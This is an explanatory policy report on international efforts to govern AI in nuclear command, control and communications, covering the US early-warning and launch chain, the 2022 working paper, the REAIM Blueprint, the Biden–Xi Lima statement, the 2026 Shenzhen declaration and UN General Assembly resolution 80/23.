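# International governance of AI in nuclear weapons systems and its legitimacy

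## Where does AI enter a nuclear weapons system?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, procedures, sensors and links a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use, and send or withhold the order. Some of the equipment dates from the Cold War, and the United States is now replacing much of its own while artificial intelligence (AI) is improving quickly. Governments are negotiating over whether AI belongs in NC3 and, if so, in which parts. On 1 December 2025, the United Nations General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on the subject, and on 19 November 2026, the United States, China and Russia issued a declaration in Shenzhen.

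Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises the first five, often called the P5, as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Under the treaty, these five promise to pursue disarmament, and most other countries forgo nuclear weapons. This unequal bargain affects the legitimacy of any new rule. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) of 2017 bans the weapons for its parties, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Umbrella states, such as Germany and Japan, have no nuclear weapons but rely on an ally's for their defence. Private developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek also have a stake, because companies now build most of the advanced models.

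This section uses the American system as its example because it is the best documented, but generalising from it requires caution. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) notes that NC3 structures are opaque and differ considerably from state to state. In China the term refers mainly to the software of technical command systems, while American usage also includes the infrastructure for monitoring, planning, deciding, and directing and managing the forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate of 250 separate American systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and a cost of $154 billion to sustain and modernise them from 2025 through 2034.

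All of this equipment has to satisfy the "always/never" requirement, as *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) calls it. The forces must always be able to carry out a presidential launch order, and a weapon must never go off by accident or without such an order. The two demands conflict because a check that guards against a mistaken launch can also delay an ordered one.

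### One alert, from sensor to launch

An intercontinental ballistic missile fired at the United States would arrive in less than thirty minutes. Infrared satellites would detect the heat of its engines within minutes of liftoff. Later in the flight, ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom would track it.

Someone then has to decide what the detections mean. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* divides this work into four stages:

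1. Surveillance: the sensors detect and report an event.
2. Correlation: analysts and computers combine the reports with intelligence.
3. Warning: automated displays show the event, and staff confirm it by voice with the sensor sites.
4. Assessment: commanders estimate how likely it is that an attack is in progress.

Confirming an event with two sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, makes it less likely that a fault in one kind of sensor will pass for an attack. The commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, helps judge whether a warning of an attack on North America is valid.

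AI has its most obvious use here. In a background essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), MIT nuclear scholar Austin Long argues that AI could compare a new track with earlier launches and add intelligence on the adversary's readiness, faster than the present process, which is already highly automated. He thinks the risk of an AI false alarm is modest compared with the risk that exists today. Su and colleagues are more worried, partly because there have been very few nuclear crises for a system to learn from. These positions are closer than they look, because decades of missile tests have produced plenty of data on what a launch looks like, but there is no comparable data on how a nuclear war begins, which is what the commander ultimately has to judge.

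If the warning appears genuine, an emergency conference connects the President, the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The President alone can authorise nuclear use. Advisers can counsel the President but must transmit and implement the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Software could sort the incoming reports for the people on the call or generate advice. Both would be uses of decision support software, which sorts information, assesses threats or proposes options for a human who decides.

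The President then chooses among options using a paper binder called the Nuclear Decision Handbook, or "Black Book". Long imagines replacing it in stages. The same pages could appear on a tablet, then with links to databases. A later version could supply information the President seems to be looking for but does not know how to request, and the next could recommend courses of action with their pros and cons. He thinks each step could be reasonable but probably adds risk. The tool becomes an adviser at no obvious point in the series, which will make a rule hard to draft.

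Machine learning already contributes to the options themselves. Long's most specific example of current use is the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which uses it for much of the initial processing of satellite images because there are too many for people to look at. Those images underlie much American targeting, both nuclear and conventional. Long also expects AI to help with adaptive planning, or drawing up options during a crisis beyond those in existing plans. Cortino and Murphy note that the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, listed "advanced decision support technology" as a possible improvement to NC3.

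The forces must then authenticate the order, verifying that it is genuine before they act on it. AI is mostly a threat at this step. Iskander Rehman, in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, raises the prospect of deepfakes that imitate key people in the nuclear chain of command. Congress addressed authentication in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which included a policy statement that AI should not compromise "the validation of communication from command authorities". Long mentions a more modest use of AI agents, the routine updating of cryptographic keys.

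The order travels as an emergency action message over landlines, undersea cables, satellites and radio, with aircraft as relays in case the ground stations are destroyed. AI could reroute the message after an attack cuts some of these links. Long considers this one of the lower risks and compares it with early packet switching, which engineers developed for such conditions and which now underlies the internet.

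Crews in missile control centres, submarines and bombers then carry out the order. If a missile fails at launch, AI could find another that covers the same target and work out which target would then go uncovered. Letting it redesign an attack in real time would be at the risky end of Long's spectrum, even if it needed the same presidential authentication as a human operator. Under the 2025 act, AI should also not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in executing a President's decision.

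Officials have mostly confirmed intentions. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for nuclear deterrence, told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would serve "improved situational awareness and timely response", according to the Modern War Institute essay. He also said that the command would keep a human "in the loop". His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has said that the first nation to harness AI responsibly for sensing, analysis, planning, logistics and command and control will gain a "profound, possibly existential advantage", according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. Neither statement identifies a particular tool. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable of February 2026, which brought together more than 60 specialists, said that AI is already part of some NC3 components. The published account describes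 AI as already used for intelligence and surveillance, but only as something that "may" serve decision-making and planning. Public information does not show how far AI has spread through the American system, let alone the Chinese or Russian one.

### Where an agreement could draw its line

The narrowest agreement would require only that a person, never a machine, give the order to launch. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that public discussion tends to begin with an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own, and that governments have found this scenario relatively easy to disavow. Some former officials would limit an agreement to the launch decision. Chris McGuire, who worked on the question in the Biden White House, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that people sometimes garble the aim into "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command,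 control and communications), which he calls "profoundly wrong". He wants AI used throughout the system, especially in early warning, with the decision to use nuclear weapons left to the President.

A wider agreement would also cover the systems that inform and execute the decision. This wording comes from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions on nuclear use. That covers nearly everything in the sequence above, from the satellites to the message network. The argument for including so much is that a President who sees a convincing but false attack on the screen, and has minutes to respond, may personally give the order because of a machine's mistake. The danger grows if people accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

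Then there are adjacent systems, which are not part of NC3 but can change what happens inside it:

- Cyber operations. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University made proposals for the case in which an AI system interferes with a rival's nuclear command network. The government on the receiving end might have minutes to decide whether it was under deliberate attack, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.
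- Submarine tracking. Missile submarines are valuable because an enemy cannot find them, so they can retaliate after a first strike. Chinese analysts have written about using shoals of underwater drones to follow American ones through narrow sea passages.
- Missile defence. A state that expects its retaliation to be shot down may want a more automatic one. Rehman raises this possibility in connection with Golden Dome, the American missile defence programme.
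- Conventional targeting. Non-nuclear weapons with AI guidance could strike command posts or sensors. Su and colleagues stress that states without nuclear weapons can acquire these too.

In each case, AI adds to nuclear risk by making a state fear that its forces would not survive a first strike. Such a state has a reason to launch on warning, before the incoming missiles land, and that posture makes it rely much more on its sensors and software. An agreement confined to NC3 would not reduce this pressure to launch early.

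Nuclear and conventional systems also overlap. The same processed satellite images are used for nuclear and conventional targeting, and the early-warning network also alerts air and missile defences. A government that agreed to limit AI in "nuclear" systems would have to say whether the limit covers such shared equipment, or deliberately leave the question open.

### Perimeter and the newer kinds of software

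Automation in this field is much older than the current debate. In the late 1950s, the American SAGE network linked air defence centres through some of the first networked computers. The most cited example is Perimeter, a semi-automated Soviet system, nicknamed Dead Hand, that was designed to ensure retaliation. Once activated, it would enable a nuclear launch if certain conditions held, with no further action by the leadership. Long traces the system to Soviet politics, arguing that the Soviet Union lacked the clear line of succession and trusted officers that allow a state to delegate launch authority. Russia reportedly still maintains the system.

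Perimeter followed conditions that its designers had set in advance, so an engineer with access to the design could in principle read and test each one. In machine learning, developers instead give a program many examples, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit them. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and it is hard to recover afterwards, which is why people call such systems "black boxes". Performance also depends on how closely a new case resembles the examples, and little in the historical record resembles a nuclear attack.

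Large language models add a further difficulty. They learn from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next, and can then summarise reports, answer questions or draft options on subjects without specialised data. Su and colleagues argue that the lack of data on nuclear crises pushes designers towards these models, and report doubts that the models can give sound advice under pressure. In several war-game experiments, they contributed to escalation. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable called AI models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, so a commander can learn little from a general certificate of reliability.

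Older automation can also be dangerous. In 1983 the partially automated Soviet warning system, Oko, malfunctioned and reported incoming American missiles; the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. A rule that covers only AI might also miss some of the most worrying machines. Perimeter, as publicly described, does not require machine learning, so a ban on AI launch decisions could fail to cover it, while a requirement of human control might cover it. Russia is also developing Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered underwater vehicle that carries a nuclear weapon. North Korea stated in 2022 that if an attack endangered its command system, a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately". It is unclear from the wording whether this describes a machine or standing orders to officers.

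### More time to decide, or less

Supporters of AI in NC3 claim that it would give leaders better information and more time. Faster processing could expose a false alarm sooner, or confirm a real attack while leaders still have minutes to consult. Critics claim that AI would introduce errors and shorten the time to decide. It could report an attack that is not happening (a false positive) or miss a real one (a false negative), and fear of false negatives drives states to automate further. Hypersonic glide missiles worsen the problem because they are harder to track and leave less time to respond.

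The disagreement about speed is partly about whether delay is harmful. Cotton wanted AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", while a panelist at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable argued that slowness can calm a crisis because it leaves room for diplomacy and other human contact. If software cut the assessment of a warning from five minutes to one, the President might gain four minutes to think. Or commanders might expect the decision sooner, and an adversary might plan on it. The same software could lead to either outcome, depending on procedures that governments mostly keep secret.

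## What have nuclear-armed states promised about AI?

No treaty limits AI in nuclear weapons systems. Since 2022, governments have made political promises, nearly all about human control, the requirement that people rather than machines decide. Governments disagree about how far this requirement extends. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan have endorsed wording that covers the systems that inform and execute a decision on nuclear use. China has accepted human control over the launch decision only. Russia, India, Israel and North Korea have endorsed neither position.

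### From the 2022 working paper to Lima

In July 2022 Britain, France and the United States submitted a working paper on responsible practices to the tenth NPT review conference. They said they would "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" sovereign decisions on nuclear use. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing governance at the nexus of artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons*, trace what happened to this sentence over the next two years.

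The promise nearly matches the American Nuclear Posture Review of the same year, so it also covers almost all of NC3 but not the adjacent systems. Its scope is wide, but it requires little in any one part of NC3. A program may still sort satellite images or assess a warning, as long as people stay in control and involved. Each government decides for itself which actions are "critical".

Elsewhere in the paper, the three governments endorsed "a deliberate process allowing leaders sufficient time" to gather information and weigh their options. The clause does not mention AI, but it is directly relevant to the dispute over speed. A government that used AI to assess a warning faster, and then expected its leader to answer sooner, would have trouble reconciling that with what it told the conference.

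The United States then tried to bring in more countries. In February 2023 it circulated a first version of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which included the same words on human control of nuclear decisions. The nuclear clause was gone by the launch in November. American officials had consulted allies and concluded that the subject needed "much more discussion", Su and colleagues report. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, which sets out principles for military AI in general, such as legal reviews and oversight by senior officials, but makes no specific promise about nuclear weapons.

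The sentence on human control reappeared in September 2024, in the Blueprint for Action from the second summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM). More than 60 countries endorsed the Blueprint, including four with nuclear weapons: France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States. China attended the summit but did not endorse the Blueprint. The wording was also weaker than before. In 2022 three of the nuclear-armed endorsers had said that they *would* maintain human control, whereas the endorsers of the Blueprint recognised a crucial need to maintain it. Most of them have no nuclear weapons, so for them the sentence describes how other states should behave.

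The REAIM summits of 2023 and 2024 each produced a separate document, and a paragraph agreed at one summit carries over to the next only if governments write it in again. The third summit was postponed from September 2025 to February 2026 (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026).

In a 2021 position paper on military AI in general, China declared that the technology should never be "a tool to start a war or pursue hegemony" and proposed that every state set up a mechanism to keep humans accountable. In May 2024, an American official publicly urged China and Russia to declare that only humans would control nuclear weapons.

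Six months later Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and "stressed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is narrower than the Western formula, because it rules out a machine that launches on its own but leaves each side free to automate early warning, assessment and the transmission of orders. It is still the only statement in the series that commits China to anything specific about AI and nuclear weapons. The Chinese foreign ministry included it in its own account of the meeting, so Beijing cannot easily dismiss it as an American interpretation. A few months later, Su and colleagues wrote that they thought it affirmed China's position but doubted whether the new Trump administration would build on it.

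The United States has also addressed the issue in domestic law. Congress's policy statement for fiscal year 2025 sets a standard for officials on authenticating and executing nuclear orders, but it does not bar AI from early warning or planning. The statement has a firmer domestic footing than anything the President says at a summit. Other countries cannot rely on it, however, because they cannot invoke an American statute against the United States and Congress can amend it without asking them.

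### What a political promise is worth in law

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) defines a treaty as an agreement "concluded between States in written form and governed by international law". A treaty binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith. If one party commits a serious breach, the others may suspend or end the treaty, and they may have other remedies. Governments usually take a formal step before they accept such obligations. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty before the President can ratify it.

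A political statement needs none of this, so leaders can agree on one in an afternoon. That speed helps when the technology changes every few months. But their successors can abandon the statement without breaking the law, so a promise from one administration may not outlast the next election.

To decide whether a promise is legally binding, lawyers ask whether the government intended to bind itself, whatever the document is called. Sometimes a public announcement is enough. In 1974 the International Court of Justice ruled that France had legally bound itself when its president and ministers announced an end to its atmospheric nuclear tests. So a sufficiently clear public promise about AI could, in principle, create a legal obligation even without a treaty.

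The promises made so far show little sign of an intention to be legally bound. The REAIM Blueprint is explicitly non-binding. In Lima the two leaders stressed a "need", a word that hardly expresses an obligation. The three Western powers came closest by writing "will maintain", but they did so in a conference paper on principles and practices, and they did not define "critical" or "involvement". General Assembly resolution 80/23 does not bind states either, since the Assembly can only recommend.

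Non-binding statements can outlast treaties. New START, which capped the deployed strategic weapons of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. The sentence "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" has been in use for more than forty years, though it binds no one. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) traces it to Ronald Reagan's 1984 State of the Union address. Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev adopted it jointly the following year. The P5 repeated it in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

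Reagan's sentence has lasted partly because it requires no particular act, so no government can be shown to have broken it short of a nuclear war. New START was much more demanding, with numerical limits, definitions and inspections that let each side point to a specific failure by the other. The promises on AI have so far been more like Reagan's sentence than New START.

The January 2022 statement is also the best-known public product of the P5's private consultations, which are known to have covered nuclear doctrines, risk reduction and a shared glossary of nuclear terms. Su and colleagues found that by March 2025 only three multilateral texts had directly addressed the use of AI in nuclear weapons: the 2022 working paper, the first version of the Political Declaration and the REAIM Blueprint. None of them came from the five as a group. Private discussion may have helped the five move toward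 a joint position, but without an agreed text, other governments have no commitment to hold them to.

### September 2026: a dialogue and a hotline

Under Donald Trump, the subject became part of wider negotiations between the United States and China. Teams led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, and the Chinese side called the exchanges candid and constructive, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi visited the White House a few days later.

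Both governments announced that they would set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. Such a channel is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting anyone's forces.

The two governments describe the agreement in different terms. The White House fact sheet called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and claimed that the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence" in place of AI (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry announced a "China-US AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). The difference may be trivial for a hotline, but it would matter in a binding text because a limit on "super intelligence"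 might not cover the ordinary image classifiers and planning tools that militaries already use.

The leaders also differed in emphasis. Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that Xi, speaking at the White House, wanted AI to remain "always under human control". He was talking about AI development generally and did not mention weapons.

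Neither government described the dialogue or the channel as a nuclear measure, although the channel could matter in a nuclear crisis. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, thinks that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. If the infrastructure were part of a nuclear command network, the assurance would have to arrive within minutes.

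A hotline would help only if the right people answered it. Stephen Wu, an investor who commented on the plan, asked whether the text defines an "incident" and "who sits at each end". The second question is especially awkward because the officials in charge of the dialogue run economic policy. A call between a treasury department and a vice premier's office might settle a dispute over a stolen model, but it would be much less useful to a missile commander whose screen has just gone blank.

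The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026". Whether it took place depends partly on what counts as an exchange. The Korea Times took the phrase to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, which did happen. There may also have been a separate session between officials. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet, and spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the question to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Taiwan's UDN later reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed a session for 27 November, and it counted the September talks as the first round. This report is good evidence that a session was planned, but it does not establish that the officials met.

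### Shenzhen: the missing clause

For about a week in November, a three-way promise on AI and nuclear weapons looked possible. On 11 November the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that China, Russia and the United States had spent weeks negotiating an agenda for a meeting of their leaders. According to a summary by Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, the main focus was AI in nuclear command and control, including rules to prevent automated decisions on nuclear use. The negotiators had largely set aside Ukraine and the Korean Peninsula. Russia was the most cautious about formal restrictions on its command systems.

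*SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ в ядерной сфере* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, gave a similar account and described the aim as an agreement to control the use of AI in the nuclear field. It also reported Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov's remark that Moscow was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament but that China opposed putting it on the agenda. This would help explain why AI was an attractive topic, since a promise about human control does not require any state to give up warheads.

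Both accounts go back to the same article, which relied on unnamed sources, so they do not corroborate each other. At that point the governments had confirmed only that they were in contact about a meeting. The article is therefore decent evidence that AI was under discussion, but weaker evidence that the three were close to agreement.

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and issued a joint declaration. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text, which has four numbered points:

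1. The three countries committed themselves to reforming the United Nations.
2. They plan to increase the supply of refined petroleum products.
3. Their leaders stressed the immunity of state officials and told the International Criminal Court not to abuse its jurisdiction.
4. They reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and preventing proliferation.

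The declaration mentions neither AI nor human control, in its preamble or elsewhere. Ozimek reports that the White House and the Russian foreign ministry published texts similar to the Chinese version, differing mainly in the order of the names, so they share the omission. The declaration therefore sets no limit on AI, even in the decision to launch.

Russia may have refused a clause on AI, which would fit the caution reported beforehand. The three governments may have deferred the question to the new dialogue, or the newspaper's sources may have exaggerated how prominent AI was. The governments have published nothing that shows which explanation is right, so the declaration does not prove that one of them vetoed a clause on AI.

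The promised dialogue on nuclear risks could include AI, but the leaders set no date, named no officials and listed no subjects. The Arms Control Association notes that the declaration lays out no steps toward limiting arsenals or managing nuclear risks. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting*, thought Trump's trip as a whole had produced "few tangible victories".

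Even so, a working dialogue would be an improvement on what came before. The United States and China last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China then declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. In 2026 their officials met quietly to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing. Under Biden, the United States held three rounds of strategic stability talks with Russia, then broke them off over the invasion of Ukraine. In a small sign of movement before the Shenzhen meeting, Xi repeated China's call for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons but left out its usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China joins in arms control.

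### Bessent's version of the Trump–Xi talks

Trump and Xi also talked separately in Shenzhen, and here an American official did claim an agreement on AI. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Several outlets reported the remarks, including The Straits Times in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* and Mint in *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but all these reports rest on the one interview.

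The Chinese account is vaguer. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That is close to what Xi had said in September. It is a proposal by Xi, whereas Bessent described something both men had accepted, and the quoted words do not mention military decisions. This differs considerably from Lima in 2024, when the Chinese foreign ministry itself recorded a joint position on nuclear weapons.

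Bessent did not present the agreement as a nuclear one. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that in the same interview he mentioned a "very robust discussion" about containing the growth of nuclear weapons, but as a separate subject. The agreement he described did not include Russia.

If China confirmed the promise, it would implicitly cover a nuclear launch, which is surely a "major military action". Bessent's statements differ on how much further it would go. A human role in "any military decisions" could extend to deciding whether a radar track is a real missile. But he also said, more narrowly, that no major military operation should start "without a human being involved". A president who ordered a nuclear strike because a program had mistaken a satellite launch for an attack would meet that condition.

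## What do states without nuclear weapons ask for?

Nuclear-armed states have made most of the promises on AI, either to one another or about themselves. The other 184 members of the United Nations took no part in the meetings in Lima or Shenzhen. On 1 December 2025, 118 of them voted for General Assembly resolution 80/23, though most of America's allies did not. The states that voted for it demanded human control over all of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). They also want the nuclear powers to publish their policies and discuss the subject in forums that include all other states.

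### Mexico's draft

Mexico, which has campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades, began consulting other governments about a draft text in July 2025. On 30 October its delegate presented the draft to the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, and said it would cost nothing and set up no new body, according to the United Nations transcript *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

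Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta sponsored the draft with Mexico from the start, and all six belong to the TPNW. The Soviet Union had its main nuclear test site in Kazakhstan, and Britain and the United States tested nuclear weapons in what is now Kiribati. The UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) shows that ten more governments, including Brazil, Indonesia and Ireland, signed on before the committee vote. None of the sponsors has nuclear weapons or relies on an ally's.

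The text became milder during the consultations. Egypt voted for it but regretted the loss of much of its ambition on disarmament. Its delegate complained that the nuclear-weapon states still did not support it, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Egypt also disliked the phrase "Possible risks" in the title, because it considers the risks real, and wanted the text to cover the weapons' whole life cycle. Switzerland praised Mexico for narrowing and balancing the text, and said this had helped win its vote. Japan also welcomed the revisions but abstained.

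Mexico had made these concessions by the time it formally submitted the draft on 16 October. The operative paragraphs of that version, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), match the ones the Assembly adopted six weeks later. The concessions persuaded Switzerland but none of the states with nuclear weapons.

### What the four paragraphs ask

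A General Assembly resolution opens with a preamble, which gives reasons, and ends with operative paragraphs, which make the requests. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the official text of resolution 80/23, has four of the latter. In plain words:

1. Until nuclear weapons are gone, people must keep control and oversight of the systems that command them, with or without AI.
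2. Nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so should publish policies and doctrines under which AI in these systems stays under human control and never starts a decision to use nuclear weapons by itself. They should also tell "relevant forums" how they put this into practice, though only voluntarily and as far as national security allows.
3. Governments should urgently work out common understandings and confidence-building measures in the disarmament bodies and treaty meetings that already exist.
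4. The subject goes on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026.

The first paragraph covers much more than the Lima statement and roughly the same ground as the 2022 Western working paper. It also applies to systems without AI, so it would cover an old automatic device such as Russia's Perimeter. It does not cover adjacent systems such as missile defence.

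The sponsors chose the verb "demands", one of the strongest the Assembly uses, though the resolution is not binding. The second paragraph is addressed to "nuclear-weapon States", which is the NPT's term for the P5, and the resolution does not define it differently. On a strict reading, that paragraph therefore does not ask India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan to publish anything. The first paragraph names no addressee, so it applies to all nine nuclear-armed states.

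The resolution does not call on any government to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications. It contains no inspections, no deadline and no definition of human control. Switzerland pointed out the last omission, telling the committee that the text does not address what is specific about keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons.

Some nuclear-armed states had already promised much of what the sponsors wanted. The preamble cites the Lima statement and the wider promise by Britain and France, and urges other governments to make similar declarations. (It does not credit the United States with the wider promise, although the United States also signed the working paper.) The first paragraph therefore adds little for Britain and France, but China would have to go well beyond the Lima statement, and Russia would be making its first such promise. The newer request is for governments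 to publish their doctrines. If a government published its doctrine and explained how it applied it, outsiders could hold the government to that doctrine, which they can hardly do with the existing promises.

The preamble also lists the sponsors' concerns: less human oversight, less time to respond, and systems that malfunction, are hacked or hallucinate (produce confident but false outputs). The paragraph on technical faults is the weakest drafting in the resolution. It lists automation bias among the "inherent technical limitations" of AI, although the term normally describes people trusting a machine too much. Switzerland thought the paragraph confused general digital risks with risks specific to AI, and might overstate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. In a separate committee vote, 94 states supported that paragraph, compared with 115 for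 the whole draft.

### The vote

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that China, India and Pakistan abstained. So no state with nuclear weapons voted in favour. Russia called the initiative premature, and France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that it neglected AI's benefits.

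How large the majority looks depends on the denominator:

- The 118 votes are 61% of the Assembly's 193 members.
- They are 69% of the 171 votes and abstentions that the Assembly recorded. The other 22 members took no part.
- They are 93% of the 127 yes and no votes.

The last figure counts under the Assembly's rules, which treat abstaining members as not voting. It also makes support look strongest, because it leaves out the 44 governments that abstained. A better measure of what states without nuclear weapons want is the share of them that voted yes, which was 118 out of 184, or 64%, a clear majority. Of the other 66, three voted no, 41 abstained and 22 were absent.

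The three opponents without nuclear weapons are hard to explain. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*, a record kept by a disarmament group, lists no explanation from Argentina or Burundi, and the Central African Republic did not vote at the committee stage. Argentina also sided with the United States and Israel in the same session against a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East, so its vote may have reflected its ties to those countries more than its views on AI.

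The 44 states that abstained in the committee vote of 31 October form a clearer pattern. The UN General Assembly's list of them includes all 29 NATO members that have no nuclear weapons of their own, as well as Japan and South Korea, which also rely on American protection. China, India and Pakistan abstained too. The remaining ten are a mixed group: Belarus, Bhutan, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Fiji, Georgia, the Marshall Islands, Monaco, Mongolia, Serbia and Ukraine.

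### Why they claim a say

A nuclear war would also affect states without nuclear weapons. Wind would carry fallout across borders, and smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests on other continents, so people could starve in countries that took no part in the war. In the same session, the Assembly adopted a resolution on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons by 135 votes to 11, with 33 abstentions. In it, the majority stressed that the effects of a detonation, "whether by accident, miscalculation or design, cannot be adequately addressed".

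AI affects the risk of nuclear war by accident or miscalculation. A government in Africa or the Pacific can try to stay out of other countries' conflicts, but it can do nothing about a false alarm in their early-warning systems. It cannot inspect the software or advise the leader who has minutes to decide, so asking for rules in advance is about the only influence it has.

Their second argument rests on the unequal bargain in the NPT. They argue that if disarmament is still far off after more than half a century, the states that have kept their side may at least ask how safely the others look after their weapons in the meantime. Some are impatient with the treaty itself. Equatorial Guinea, a co-sponsor, told the committee in a statement on another resolution that the NPT distributes privileges unevenly and that no nuclear weapon is a responsible one.

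Their third reason is secrecy, since outsiders cannot check how much AI a nuclear-armed state has put into its nuclear weapons systems. According to the Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), non-nuclear states that favour disarmament argue that this makes rivals more suspicious of each other and complicates the security assurances that other countries have received. The article does not name these governments, so it is better evidence that some states make the argument than that the whole majority shares it.

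Russia answered that states with nuclear weapons should be the main participants in such talks because the subject is extremely sensitive. This argument has some merit, since a government that has never run an early-warning network may be badly placed to write technical rules for one. But the sponsors hardly tried to write such rules. They asked nuclear-armed states to set out their own rules and explain how they apply them, and a government can ask for that without having nuclear forces of its own.

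### Supporters of the ban treaty and other non-aligned states

Asking for human control is awkward for TPNW supporters, because a rule on the proper way to command nuclear weapons might look like acceptance that some states may keep them. The sponsors therefore wrote "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" into each of the first three operative paragraphs. They also stated in the preamble that reducing nuclear risks is no substitute for disarmament. Zimbabwe (2025) explained that it had voted yes "not as a license for any use or threat of use of nuclear weapons" but to keep the weapons under full human control until they are eliminated.

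The majority was wider than the membership of the ban treaty (TPNW), which had 74 parties in October 2025. Egypt, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Singapore have not joined the treaty but voted for the resolution in committee. Egypt bases its demands on what the nuclear powers promised in the older NPT. It resists anything that might let them present risk reduction as progress on disarmament, which is why it was so concerned that the text had become less ambitious.

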